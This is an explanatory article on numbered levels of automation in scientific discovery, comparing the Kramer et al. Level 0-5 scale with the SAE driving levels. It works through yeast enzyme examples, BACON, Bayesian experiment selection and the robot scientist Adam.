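# Levels of Automation in Scientific Discovery

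## What does it mean to automate science?

The automation of science is the use of machines for work that a researcher would otherwise do, from weighing chemicals to thinking up a hypothesis. Much of this automation is old and routine, such as laboratory instruments that queue their own samples and computers that fit curves to data. A few research groups have gone much further and built *robot scientists*, systems that form hypotheses, select experiments, run them with laboratory robots and revise the hypotheses based on the results. Several researchers have tried to rank this range of automation by numbered levels, much as engineers do for self-driving cars. One such scale, by Kramer, Cerrato, Brugger, Džeroski and King, runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. These levels are hard to interpret without a picture of the whole research process that machines are taking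 over.

### The discovery cycle

Research repeats a series of steps, the *discovery cycle*, which is the same in a kitchen as in a laboratory. Suppose a home baker's loaves come out flat every winter. The cycle starts with a *question*, which here is why the loaves fail to rise. The baker then proposes a *hypothesis*, a possible answer that could turn out to be wrong, such as that the kitchen is too cold for the yeast. *Experimental design* means planning a fair test. She decides to split one batch of dough in two and leave half on the counter and half by the radiator, with the same flour, rising time and oven for both. *Execution* is the kneading, waiting, baking and measuring. In the *analysis*, she compares the loaves' heights and judges whether the difference is bigger than the usual difference between two loaves. Finally, she *revises* what she believes and perhaps *communicates* it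 in a note on the recipe card. If the radiator loaf rose well, she has a new question, such as what temperature is best. If it came out just as flat, she needs a new hypothesis, such as that the yeast is stale.

In this example, the execution is physical work and the rest is intellectual. In a field whose experiments run on a computer, execution has no physical part either.

Scientists often use shorter versions of the cycle. Chemists looking for a new drug speak of design, make and test. For a search among ideas, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, give the parallel sequence hypothesise, validate and revise beliefs. They add that the cycle need not start at any particular step. A researcher who begins with a conjecture and tries to refute it follows the philosopher Karl Popper, while one who begins with observations and looks for patterns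 is closer to Francis Bacon. Once the cycle repeats, the two approaches differ only in where they started.

*A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, a 2023 OECD essay by Ross King, who builds robot scientists, and Hector Zenil, describes how a robot scientist carries out the loop. The robot scientist starts with background knowledge about one area of science, represented with logic and probability theory. It forms a new hypothesis, identifies an efficient experiment to test it, and programs a laboratory robot to run the experiment. It then analyses the results and updates the probability of each hypothesis. The loop repeats until resources run out or only one theory fits both the background knowledge and the evidence.

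Few laboratories automate the whole loop, and machines can take over the physical and intellectual steps separately. A sample changer on a nuclear magnetic resonance machine (used to work out the structure of molecules) feeds in one sample after another, which saves a good deal of labour. Coley and colleagues consider its effect on discovery modest, because the chemist still does the thinking. In the opposite arrangement, which is also common, software proposes a promising compound, and a chemist has to judge whether it can be made and then make it by hand.

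### Automation and autonomy

*Automation* is a machine's performance of a task that a person would otherwise do. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a system decides for itself what to do, including when results are unexpected. People often use the words interchangeably, but Coley and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a toy slot car, which sets its own speed around a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Both work without a driver in the environment they were designed for. But the track determines nearly everything the toy does, whereas the self-driving car has to respond to roadworks and cyclists that nobody listed in advance. Coley and colleagues see no precise threshold between automation and autonomy; they look for some decision-making and some ability to adapt when things don't go as planned.

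A baker could buy a bread machine that kneads, waits and bakes without help. The machine follows a fixed sequence, so it bakes the dough even if the dough has not risen.

In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) explain that an automated laboratory process needs exact, unambiguous instructions, while an autonomous one can take a goal and work out how to reach it. Their own platform searches for small, dye-like molecules. It predicts which molecules will have the desired properties, plans how to make them, runs the reactions in 96-well plates, isolates and measures the products, and uses the measurements to update its predictions. The machine-learning software kept proposing reactions and conditions that were new to the platform, which a rigid script could not have handled. The designers therefore let the four software agents that run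 the equipment change the order, length and even the choice of operations, for instance by adding a purification step for each reaction that worked.

This flexibility can make the finished workflow harder to follow, because it may differ considerably from the one the experiment's designer proposed. It also means that an autonomous platform completes fewer experiments than one that repeats a fixed routine. Canty and colleagues also argue that autonomy is not simply a higher degree of automation. People can do some of the manual tasks on an autonomous platform where that is more efficient, and a process that engineers have completely automated and perfectly specified leaves the machine no decisions to make.

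A laboratory can therefore have much of one quality and little of the other, which makes it hard to describe with a single number. Coley and colleagues instead proposed seven questions: how broad the goal is, how tightly people have constrained the search, how the system selects experiments, how much its search improves on trying everything, who or what performs the experiments, how the results are interpreted, and whether the outcome adds to wider scientific knowledge. The answers describe a system fairly well, but they do not add up to a score, so two systems with different answers have no obvious ranking.

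### Where numbered levels came from

The practice of numbering levels of automation began with undersea work in the 1970s, when engineers wanted machines to search, recover objects and handle tools at depths that were dangerous for divers. Some of these jobs were always the same and suited fixed automation, but many were different each time, and no robot of the period could do them alone. A human operator at the surface therefore had to divide the work with a computer. They could share control, both acting on the same task at once, or trade it, with the computer controlling the whole task until the operator took over again.

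Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, describe ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. At higher levels, the computer first offers options, then recommends one, then acts on its recommendation if the person approves. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the tenth level it decides and acts without the person. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the influence of this scale through the levels of driving automation to current schemes for grading AI agents. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

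A single ladder has two weaknesses. It treats every gain for the computer as a loss for the person, and it doesn't show which part of the job the computer has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses the second by dividing any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, from low to high. An instrument that records measurements all night and leaves the chemist to interpret them would score high for gathering and low for everything else. The paper also warns that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Someone who no longer has to steer may instead have to watch the machine steer, which can be hard to do well.

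### The driving levels

Scientists eventually copied their scale of automation from J3016, a standard that SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) first issued in 2014. The familiar level names are those in the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The standard covers the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination.

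| SAE level and 2021 name | What the feature does | Who copes when it fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 0, no driving automation | At most gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | The driver, who is driving throughout | Not applicable |
| SAE Level 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who supervises constantly | Limited conditions |
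| SAE Level 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who supervises constantly | Limited conditions |
| SAE Level 3, conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | A person who is ready to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction | Limited conditions |
| SAE Level 4, high driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | The system | Limited conditions |
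| SAE Level 5, full driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | The system | All conditions in which people can drive |

The sharpest distinction is between SAE Level 2 and SAE Level 3. A car at SAE Level 2 may keep its lane and its distance for an hour, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, because the car does not reliably detect and respond to everything on the road. For example, General Motors' Super Cruise in 2021 let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but used a camera to check that they were still paying attention. At SAE Level 3, drivers may stop paying attention to the road. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, insisted in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that there is no level between the two, although carmakers use the term "Level 2-Plus" in their marketing. If a feature does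 all the driving but makes mistakes, so that someone has to keep watching, it is an SAE Level 2 feature.

SAE Level 3 and SAE Level 4 differ in the *fallback*, the engineers' word for the response to a breakdown or to conditions that the car cannot handle. At SAE Level 3 the car has to deal with anything urgent, and then it may hand over to the person in the driver's seat. It may pull over by itself when there is a hard shoulder, but if the failure happens on a bridge without one, the person may have to act. That possibility is enough to keep the car at SAE Level 3. At SAE Level 4 the car must always bring itself to a reasonably safe state.

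Remote help makes the same boundary clearer. Wendling's example is a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in a control centre steers the car round with a joystick, a person is driving, and the car is at SAE Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is at SAE Level 4, because taking advice does not lower a system's level.

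Neither SAE Level 4 nor SAE Level 5 requires a person to take over. The levels differ in their *operational design domain*, the conditions under which engineers designed the system to function. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. A Level 4 system is limited to a domain of this kind, while a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a person could. A Level 4 domain can be very narrow. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) includes two Level 4 examples, a feature that finds a space in a nearby car park and a ride-hailing vehicle that serves customers across a whole area. A passenger can learn from the level who is responsible, but also needs to know the operational design domain to judge how much the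 car can do.

Two more rules matter to anyone who borrows the scheme: a level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip, and it depends on the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what they do in practice. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. The latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), drops the short names for the levels because they caused confusion. It replaces "High Driving Automation" with a description of automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive in order to reduce risk. Scales for science that predate the change still use the terms partial, conditional, high and full.

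### Why scientists borrowed the scheme

King and Zenil turned to the driving levels because they wanted to know how much AI was contributing to science, and there is no agreed way to measure scientific progress. Two methods for estimating whether a single field is speeding up could give different rates, and prizes are affected by bias and subjectivity. The driving levels avoid this difficulty because they measure how much a person still has to do, not the value of the journey. King and Zenil thought the same approach could work for research, which also involves "a transfer of responsibility from humans to machines". They asked that any such classification be easy to apply and not need constant updating.

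The analogy with driving is weaker when it comes to noticing errors. At SAE Level 3, a person takes over after an alert or an obvious malfunction, and a car's malfunctions are usually obvious within seconds. A robot scientist that draws a false conclusion from a contaminated sample may give no sign of trouble, and the mistake can be stored with its other conclusions and affect the next experiment. It is therefore harder to say who is responsible for noticing errors in a laboratory than on a road, even when it is clear who did what. King and Zenil called their framework a work in progress, and wanted its levels to depend on the quantity and quality of the input and execution that research still requires from human scientists.

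## What are the six levels, and what changes from one to the next?

King helped write a second, shorter scale at about the same time. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) surveys programs that find equations in data and laboratories that run their own experiments. It ranks these systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how far they can work alone.

The scale consists of one table and a few sentences of commentary. Two of its terms need defining. In a *closed loop*, a system's own results determine its next hypothesis or experiment, without a person relaying the information. A *domain* is the range of questions, hypotheses, instruments and materials a system can work with.

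| Level | Name | What the machine does | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Nothing; people do science as they did before computers | None |
| 1 | Machine assistance | Automates some aspect of science, such as analysing data | Most current uses of machine learning |
| 2 | Partial automation | Performs one important part of the discovery cycle entirely by itself | AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; real-time weather forecasting |
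| 3 | Conditional automation | Runs the full discovery cycle as a closed loop in a restricted domain | A separate list of robot scientists |
| 4 | High automation | Runs closed loops in multiple scientific domains, with a limited ability to set its own goals | No existing system |
| 5 | Full automation | Performs all aspects of science, with no need for a person to intervene | No existing system |

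### Reading the definitions

In the original definitions, a computer automates an aspect of science at Level 1 and *fully* automates an *important* aspect at Level 2. Level 1 automation can still be indispensable. King and Zenil's OECD essay, which defines its own first level in much the same way, gives the example of the Kepler space telescope. Kepler collected so much data, with such weak signals, that astronomers could have found few or no planets without computers to analyse it.

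The essay also counts weather forecasting as partial automation. Sensors send in measurements almost in real time, and computers process them and run the simulation with little help, but people devised the model of the atmosphere that the computers run. AlphaFold 2 is harder to place. King and Zenil left open whether it belonged at the first, second or third level of their scale, and pointed out that its impressive predictions had brought little understanding of how proteins fold. Kramer and colleagues put it at Level 2 without discussing the alternatives.

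For Level 3, Kramer and colleagues refer to a list that now has 38 entries, most of them in chemistry, materials science and drug discovery. It includes Eve, a robot scientist that looks for new uses for existing drugs, but also whole companies and consortia, such as Recursion and the Acceleration Consortium, so an entry is weak evidence that any particular machine meets the definition. Every system Kramer and colleagues know of can run only a small, stereotyped set of experiments. Few AI researchers have worked on inventing new kinds of tests for the equipment at hand, which is a different task from choosing the cheapest test from a menu. Kramer and colleagues write that nobody has yet attempted to automate the creation of a whole new theory, with its own theoretical terms and measuring devices.

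### Three versions of one table

The scale has appeared in three versions: a preprint in May 2023, a revision in May 2025, and a journal article with the same title by Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026). The level names, definitions and examples did not change, and all three versions report no existing system at Level 4 or Level 5. The wording of that assessment dates from 2023. The journal accepted the article in December 2025, so by late 2026 even the latest version of the assessment was a year old.

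The text around the table changed more. The list of systems for Level 3 grew from ten entries to 38. The later versions also drop the first version's claim that the scale would make it easy to assign a level and would not need constant revision. The journal article may confuse readers because its Level 3 row still refers to the list of robot scientists by its old table number, which now belongs to a table about methods for finding equations.

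A forecast in the 2023 preprint also disappeared. Participants at a 2020 workshop had estimated that systems at the second and third levels would be in wide use within five years, those at the fourth within 10 to 15 years, and those at the fifth within 20 to 30. The preprint applied these dates to its own levels, and King and Zenil applied them to theirs. But the two schemes define the fourth level differently. King and Zenil's systems close the loop at that level, while those of Kramer and colleagues have already done so at Level 3. The forecast cannot be checked without knowing which definition the participants had in mind.

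### One enzyme at six levels

The levels are easier to compare using a real problem in yeast biology, which is to find the gene that carries the instructions for making a particular enzyme. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a specific chemical reaction. Biologists are confident that yeast contains certain enzymes because the reactions take place, but for some of these enzymes they do not know which gene is responsible.

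At Level 0, a biologist does everything. She reads about similar organisms, picks a gene that might make the enzyme, and obtains a strain of yeast that lacks it. She grows this strain and ordinary yeast side by side, each with and without a nutrient connected to the enzyme's reaction. If the gene does make the enzyme, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. She measures the growth, plots it by hand and decides whether her guess was right.

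At Level 1, machine assistance, a researcher can ask a computer to compare a gene from another organism with yeast genes, or to fit a curve to her measurements. She still decides what to compare, interprets the answer, and does all the laboratory work.

Level 2 can take quite different forms. In one, software handles the whole hypothesis step by a procedure that Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe:

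1. The software finds enzymes that take part in yeast metabolism but have no known gene.
2. For each enzyme, it looks up the genes that make it in other organisms and collects the corresponding protein sequences.
3. It searches yeast for the most similar sequences.
4. It records each match as a hypothesis that one particular yeast gene makes that enzyme.

The biologist then has a list of candidates, often several for one enzyme, which she has to test herself. Another form of Level 2 leaves her with almost the opposite job. She thinks of the candidates and plans the experiment, a robot mixes the liquids and grows the yeast, and she interprets the results. Sparkes and colleagues describe this division of labour as typical of automated laboratories. Both forms automate one important part of the cycle.

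At Level 3, software and robots work together in a cycle of forming and testing hypotheses. Adam, the first robot scientist, did this with yeast. Its software turned each hypothesis into an experiment, choosing the strains and nutrients and arranging them on plates with many small wells. The robot grew the yeast and repeatedly measured how cloudy each well was, which indicated how much yeast it contained. Other software smoothed the growth curves, extracted features such as the growth rate and the delay before growth began, and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The result supported or counted against the hypothesis and could be used to update a computer model of yeast metabolism, from which the next hypotheses came.

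Once a Level 3 system is running, people mostly look after the machine. In *Robot scientists* (2023), King, Peter and Courtney report that Adam needed technicians only to add laboratory supplies from time to time and remove waste. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (2017) adds equipment maintenance to these tasks. Before Adam started, people had chosen yeast and the question about its enzymes, supplied the model of metabolism, and decided to use growth as the evidence.

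This preparation explains a disagreement over what to call such machines. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who has challenged researchers to build an AI scientist capable of winning a Nobel Prize by 2050, describes Adam and Eve in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) as "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people designed the problem and the process in detail. The table, by contrast, uses *autonomy* in its caption and *automation* in the names of its rows. Its phrase "full cycle" also has to be read loosely at Level 3. The survey's list of research steps starts with a scientific question and ends with communication, but its account of how robot scientists work starts with a hypothesis and ends with the analysis that leads to the next one.

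The authors know of no system at either of the last two levels, so any examples are hypothetical. A Level 4 system might look for yeast genes and also study battery materials, with suitable instruments for each. After finding the gene for one enzyme, it might decide by itself to investigate what switches that gene on. People would probably still set the overall purpose and budget, and help with questions outside the system's domains, although the table does not describe their role.

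At Level 5, the biologist would not be needed. The system would decide whether yeast enzymes were worth studying, find or invent a suitable test, carry it out, and explain the discovery to other scientists. It is less clear whether a technician could still deliver the yeast. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020) argues that depending on outside reagents, instruments and protocols does not make a laboratory less autonomous. On that view, Level 5 rules out human help with the research but allows deliveries. A stricter reader could take "no human intervention" to exclude the technician as well.

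### A different measure at each boundary

The definitions use a different test at almost every boundary between levels, although the yeast example seems to show a single change, a steady fall in the biologist's share of the work.

Levels 1 and 2 differ in how much of one task the machine performs, so a program's level depends on how finely one divides the research. A program that fits growth curves does all of the curve fitting but only some of the analysis. It is at Level 2 if curve fitting counts as an important part of the cycle, but at Level 1 if the relevant part is analysis. The table doesn't list which parts are important.

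Level 3 differs from Level 2 in that the parts are connected, so improving one component cannot take it past Level 2. Even an error-free AlphaFold 2 would not choose which protein to study next or run an experiment to check its prediction. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* similarly observes that separate devices under a driver's supervision can satisfy SAE driving Levels 0 to 2, whereas SAE Levels 3 to 5 require an integrated system that can operate in a closed loop.

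Level 4 differs from Level 3 in two ways, a broader domain and some ability to set goals. The table doesn't show how to classify a system with only one of these, which would do more than Level 3 requires but not fully match the description of Level 4. For example, a laboratory that ran closed loops in both genetics and battery chemistry, but always on problems that people assigned, would have the breadth without the goal-setting. A robot that chose its own questions but studied only yeast would set goals in too narrow a domain.

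Finally, Level 5 depends on whether research still needs people at all. Unlike the earlier tests, this one covers everything the machine cannot do, so a single task that only a person could perform would keep a system below Level 5, even if it did the rest of science superbly.

These tests also come in a different order from those for cars, although the names are the same. "Conditional" automation in driving depends on a person who is ready to take over, and SAE Level 4 removes that condition. The science scale has no test for who handles failures. Its Level 3 is conditional only in that the system works in a restricted domain, which is also true of SAE Level 4. A robot scientist that handled every breakdown in its own narrow field would resemble a car at SAE Level 4 but be at Level 3 of the science scale.

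A system can pass a later test and fail an earlier one because the tests measure different things. Sparkes and colleagues mention EURISKO, a program of the late 1970s that developed from an "automated mathematician" and could be applied to other kinds of task. Engineers used it to improve the design of microchips. It had some of the breadth associated with Level 4 decades before the survey appeared. But Sparkes and colleagues point out that most discovery programs do not feed their results back into a model of their experiments, or design or run experiments themselves.

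A theorem prover, a program that derives mathematical results by logic, can have the opposite profile. In King and Zenil's example, people supply the initial information, and the program can then keep producing new theorems without help. It works almost without people, as at Level 5, but its field is too narrow for Level 4.

The simplest way to classify these cases is to require a system to pass every test up to its level. Under this rule, EURISKO's breadth could not raise it above Level 2 unless it also closed the loop, and the theorem prover could be no higher than Level 3. The rule gives a definite answer but hides what is unusual about each program. For instance, a Level 2 rating doesn't show whether a system could move to a new field. The seven questions that Coley and colleagues proposed would show these differences.

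The order of the levels could still help predict how the technology will develop. Kitano expects AI scientists to become more automated first and more autonomous later, with a wider range of experiments and more complex hypotheses as the next step after Adam and Eve. If laboratories follow that path, most will pass the tests in roughly the order of the table, and exceptions such as EURISKO will be rare. But this expectation is about engineering and investment, and a group with different aims could build breadth or goal-setting first.

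In addition to using the levels, Kramer and colleagues sort 12 existing benchmarks, or standard tests, by the kind of feedback a system receives, the type of data, the steps of research involved, and whether the problems are open-ended. Only DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world in which AI agents complete scientific quests, covers all the steps. Ten of the 12 are not open-ended. A good score on most of these tests can show that a system analyses data or designs experiments well, but gives little evidence of whether it could find a worthwhile question for itself.

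### Autonomy and skill

A level also doesn't measure how good the science is. Kramer and colleagues compare scientists with drivers. Every human driver is autonomous, but very few are skilful enough to win a Formula 1 race, just as few of the many people who can do research without supervision will ever win a Nobel Prize. The first version of the survey argued that scientific ability forms a continuum from simple research up to the work of Newton or Einstein, much as chess ability runs from novice to grandmaster.

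A less autonomous system can therefore be more skilled than a more autonomous one. AlphaFold 2 is at Level 2, but two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. A robot that runs the whole cycle to answer minor questions about yeast is higher, at Level 3. Even a machine that performed every step of research unaided could produce work as ordinary as that of most scientists. For this reason, Kramer and colleagues treat Level 5 as one step towards Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge, which requires machines both to work highly autonomously and to match or surpass the best human scientists.

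Autonomy is harder to separate from skill when skill is low. A human driver can be autonomous only after learning to drive well enough to do without an instructor. The driving levels include a similar minimum, since a feature that needs constant watching cannot be rated above SAE Level 2. The science scale has no such minimum. A robot scientist could close its loop, reach false conclusions half the time and still meet the wording of Level 3, even if a biologist had to repeat every experiment before anyone could use the results.

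Mistakes of this kind can come from an incomplete model rather than a lack of autonomy. Sparkes and colleagues describe one case in which Adam concluded that a gene made a certain enzyme. The gene was already known to help regulate metabolism, which could also explain the changes in growth, but Adam's model did not include that form of regulation. More freedom to choose experiments would not have helped unless the system could also detect that its model was incomplete. A better model might have prevented the error without changing the division of work between Adam and its technicians.

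## What separates partial automation from a closed loop?

A Level 2 system carries out one part of research and leaves a person to decide what happens next, while a Level 3 system uses the result directly to choose its own next step. One can tell them apart by asking who supplies the question, who supplies the model, and who chooses the next step.

### Programs that stop after one step

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on that problem for decades before Google DeepMind built the program. People also selected the known structures it learned from and decided how to score its predictions. Learning how sequence relates to shape from these examples automated much of the model-building, but people chose the question.

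A program that only makes predictions does not choose the next step. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the AlphaFold database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, but he argues that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy. A program can make predictions without identifying which question matters, proposing an explanation or designing a decisive experiment.

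In weather forecasting, people supply the question and, traditionally, the equations for the atmosphere. Some newer forecasting programs learn from past weather instead, which changes the source of the model but not the level of automation. Routine forecasting is not a closed loop, because the forecast does not determine what is measured next. The computer runs repeatedly with new measurements, but these come from the same stations and satellites regardless of the last forecast.

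The missing ability is choosing which example to learn from next, which is called *active learning* in machine learning. AlphaFold 2 instead learned from examples that people had already collected. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* that active learning is the branch of machine learning most like the scientific method, since scientists also decide what to observe next.

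### BACON and the planets

BACON, an early program that came close to this boundary, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley created it in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. It compared two quantities while everything else stayed constant, combined them into new quantities, and stopped when one of these had nearly the same value in every row.

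Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, shows how this works. The table uses modern figures, with the Earth's distance and year both set to 1.

| Planet | Distance *D* | Year *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

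Distance and year rise together, so the program tries their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies it by distance to get *D*²/*P*. That quantity rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two together. The result, *D*³/*P*², is the same for all three planets, which is Kepler's third law. Real measurements never agree exactly, so BACON treats values as constant if they stay within a set range.

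The steps are simple because people had already done most of the astronomy. They had used observations from a moving Earth to work out the planets' distances from the Sun, and had left out irrelevant facts such as colour. King valued BACON for showing that a machine could carry out part of the reasoning behind a discovery in explicit steps, not for the laws it produced, which scientists already knew.

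BACON could also ask its user to record data that were missing from the table, as Kramer and colleagues point out. The program chose the next observation, but a person had to make it and type in the result. In 1990, Żytkow and his colleagues connected a later equation-finding program, FAHRENHEIT, to real electrochemistry experiments. King describes this as the first time an AI system directly controlled laboratory equipment.

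### How a loop chooses its next experiment

To close the loop, a machine needs a way to represent its confidence in each hypothesis, a rule for choosing experiments, and a rule for updating that confidence from the results. Probabilities can be used for all three. Suppose exactly one of three yeast genes, A, B and C, encodes a certain enzyme. Before the experiment, the system assigns each gene a *prior probability* of being the right one, based on its resemblance to genes in other organisms. These probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

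The system can run a growth test on any of the genes. The test is positive with probability 0.9 if the gene is the right one and 0.1 if it is not. After each test, the system revises its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the result. P(*h*) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of getting that result if the hypothesis is true. P(*e*) is the overall probability of the result, the sum of P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) over all the hypotheses. P(*h* | *e*) is the revised probability of the hypothesis, given the result.

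Suppose the system tests gene A and the result is negative.

| Right gene | Prior | Chance of a negative test of A | Prior × chance | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The numbers in the fourth column add up to 0.50, and dividing each by this total gives the revised probabilities. Gene B is now the most probable, so the system tests it next. A positive result would raise its probability to 0.91, while a negative one would lower it to 0.12 and make C the most probable at 0.69. Gene A's probability never drops to zero, because the first test could have been wrong.

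The general rule is to pick the test that should reduce uncertainty the most, which here happens to be the test of the favourite. One can measure this reduction in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At the start, testing A should yield 0.53 bits on average, compared with 0.46 for B and 0.36 for C. After the negative result, testing A again would yield only 0.21 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for B and 0.49 for C.

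B and C are now so close that the system can choose between them on price. If the nutrient for testing B cost twice as much as the one for C, testing C would yield far more information per dollar, even though B is more likely to be right.

The first working robot scientist weighed cost in a slightly different way. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, defined the goal as eliminating all hypotheses but the correct one at the lowest expected cost:

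EC(*H*, *T*) = the minimum over *t* of [*C*(*t*) + *p*(*t*) × EC(*H*₊, *T* − *t*) + (1 − *p*(*t*)) × EC(*H*₋, *T* − *t*)]

*H* is the set of remaining hypotheses and *T* is the set of available tests. *C*(*t*) is the price of test *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the probability that it comes out positive. *H*₊ and *H*₋ are the hypotheses that would survive a positive and a negative result. The total cost of choosing a test is its price plus the average cost of the tests still needed afterwards.

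Solving this exactly requires planning for every possible sequence of results, which takes too long for all but small problems. The system therefore estimated the cost of finishing by multiplying the average price of the remaining tests by the number it was likely to need. It calculated that number by taking −log₂ of each hypothesis's probability, rounding up, and averaging the results, weighted by probability. For the three genes at the start, the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.7 tests. This method assumes that every test gives a clear answer and eliminates the hypotheses that conflict with that answer, whereas Bayes' rule can allow for errors.

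### The robot scientist before Adam

King's group first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. It had to rediscover which genes code for the enzymes that yeast uses to produce three amino acids. The background knowledge was a logical model of this part of yeast's chemistry. The model predicts that a strain will grow only if a chain of reactions leads from the available nutrients to each of the three amino acids.

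The system formed hypotheses by *abduction*, which means inferring a fact that would explain an observation. For example, if cells must make the amino acid tryptophan to grow, and a strain with a missing gene does not grow, one explanation is that the strain cannot make tryptophan. The missing gene may then encode an enzyme in the pathway that makes it. The strain could have failed to grow for another reason, so the system had to test the hypothesis.

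Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the 360 experiments available to the robot. It had eight strains, each lacking a different gene, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs. The most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Running every experiment would have taken over 180 days, so the team allowed five rounds, or ten days. They compared the system's strategy with two simpler ones, choosing at random and always choosing the cheapest experiment.

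According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the system's strategy cut costs threefold compared with choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (2001), Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues found that the strategy reached 80% accuracy in four days, compared with six for random choice and ten for choosing the cheapest experiment, but that choosing the cheapest experiment cost less in total. The strategy's advantage in speed is therefore better established than its advantage in cost.

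The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes the finding that the robot and the best of these people needed about the same number of rounds to reach a given accuracy. The comparison used one small puzzle with a fixed set of experiments, so it is weak evidence about scientific ability in general.

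The 2004 system designed the experiments and interpreted the data without human help, but a technician still moved the trays of yeast in and out of the incubators. The technician supplied no information, so the loop was closed for the purpose of choosing experiments. However, Level 3 also requires the machine to automate the full cycle, and here a person did part of the execution. King has since said, in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), that the cycle was not fully automated at that point and that the system found nothing new.

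### Adam

Adam removed both limitations. It had its own freezer, incubators and robot arms, and it began by repeating the amino acid task without anyone moving trays. The results were slightly better than the original ones. The group then gave it a problem they did not know the answers to, which was to find the genes for yeast enzymes that had no known gene.

This required a much larger logical model, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. Abduction by pure logic was too slow at this scale, so Adam relied on matching yeast genes with those of other organisms. Gower and colleagues partly attribute Adam's success to its narrow focus on linking one gene to one enzyme. The group had left many known facts about yeast out of the model, so Adam could produce only hypotheses that its equipment could test.

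Adam chose its experiments for the new problem by a more rigid procedure than the cost formula. According to the 2009 paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam picked nutrients within two reactions of the enzyme in question. It then ran the standard comparison with ordinary yeast, repeating each combination of strain and nutrient 24 times on a 96-well plate. Many repeats were necessary because the effects were small, as biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss stops yeast growing altogether.

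Adam's best-known discoveries are weaker evidence for clever experiment selection than one might expect. The group demonstrated cost-based selection on a problem they had already solved, while the new results came from applying one careful design to each candidate gene. Both studies automated the path from hypothesis to conclusion, but Adam had fewer choices about what to do next in the second.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no earlier evidence, and Adam's results supported them at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Six others already had good support in the scientific literature, and Adam had treated the enzymes as unsolved only because its database was incomplete. These six served as an accidental check on the method. Of the last two, the one about the regulatory gene that Adam's model could not represent was probably wrong, and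 the other had too little evidence either way.

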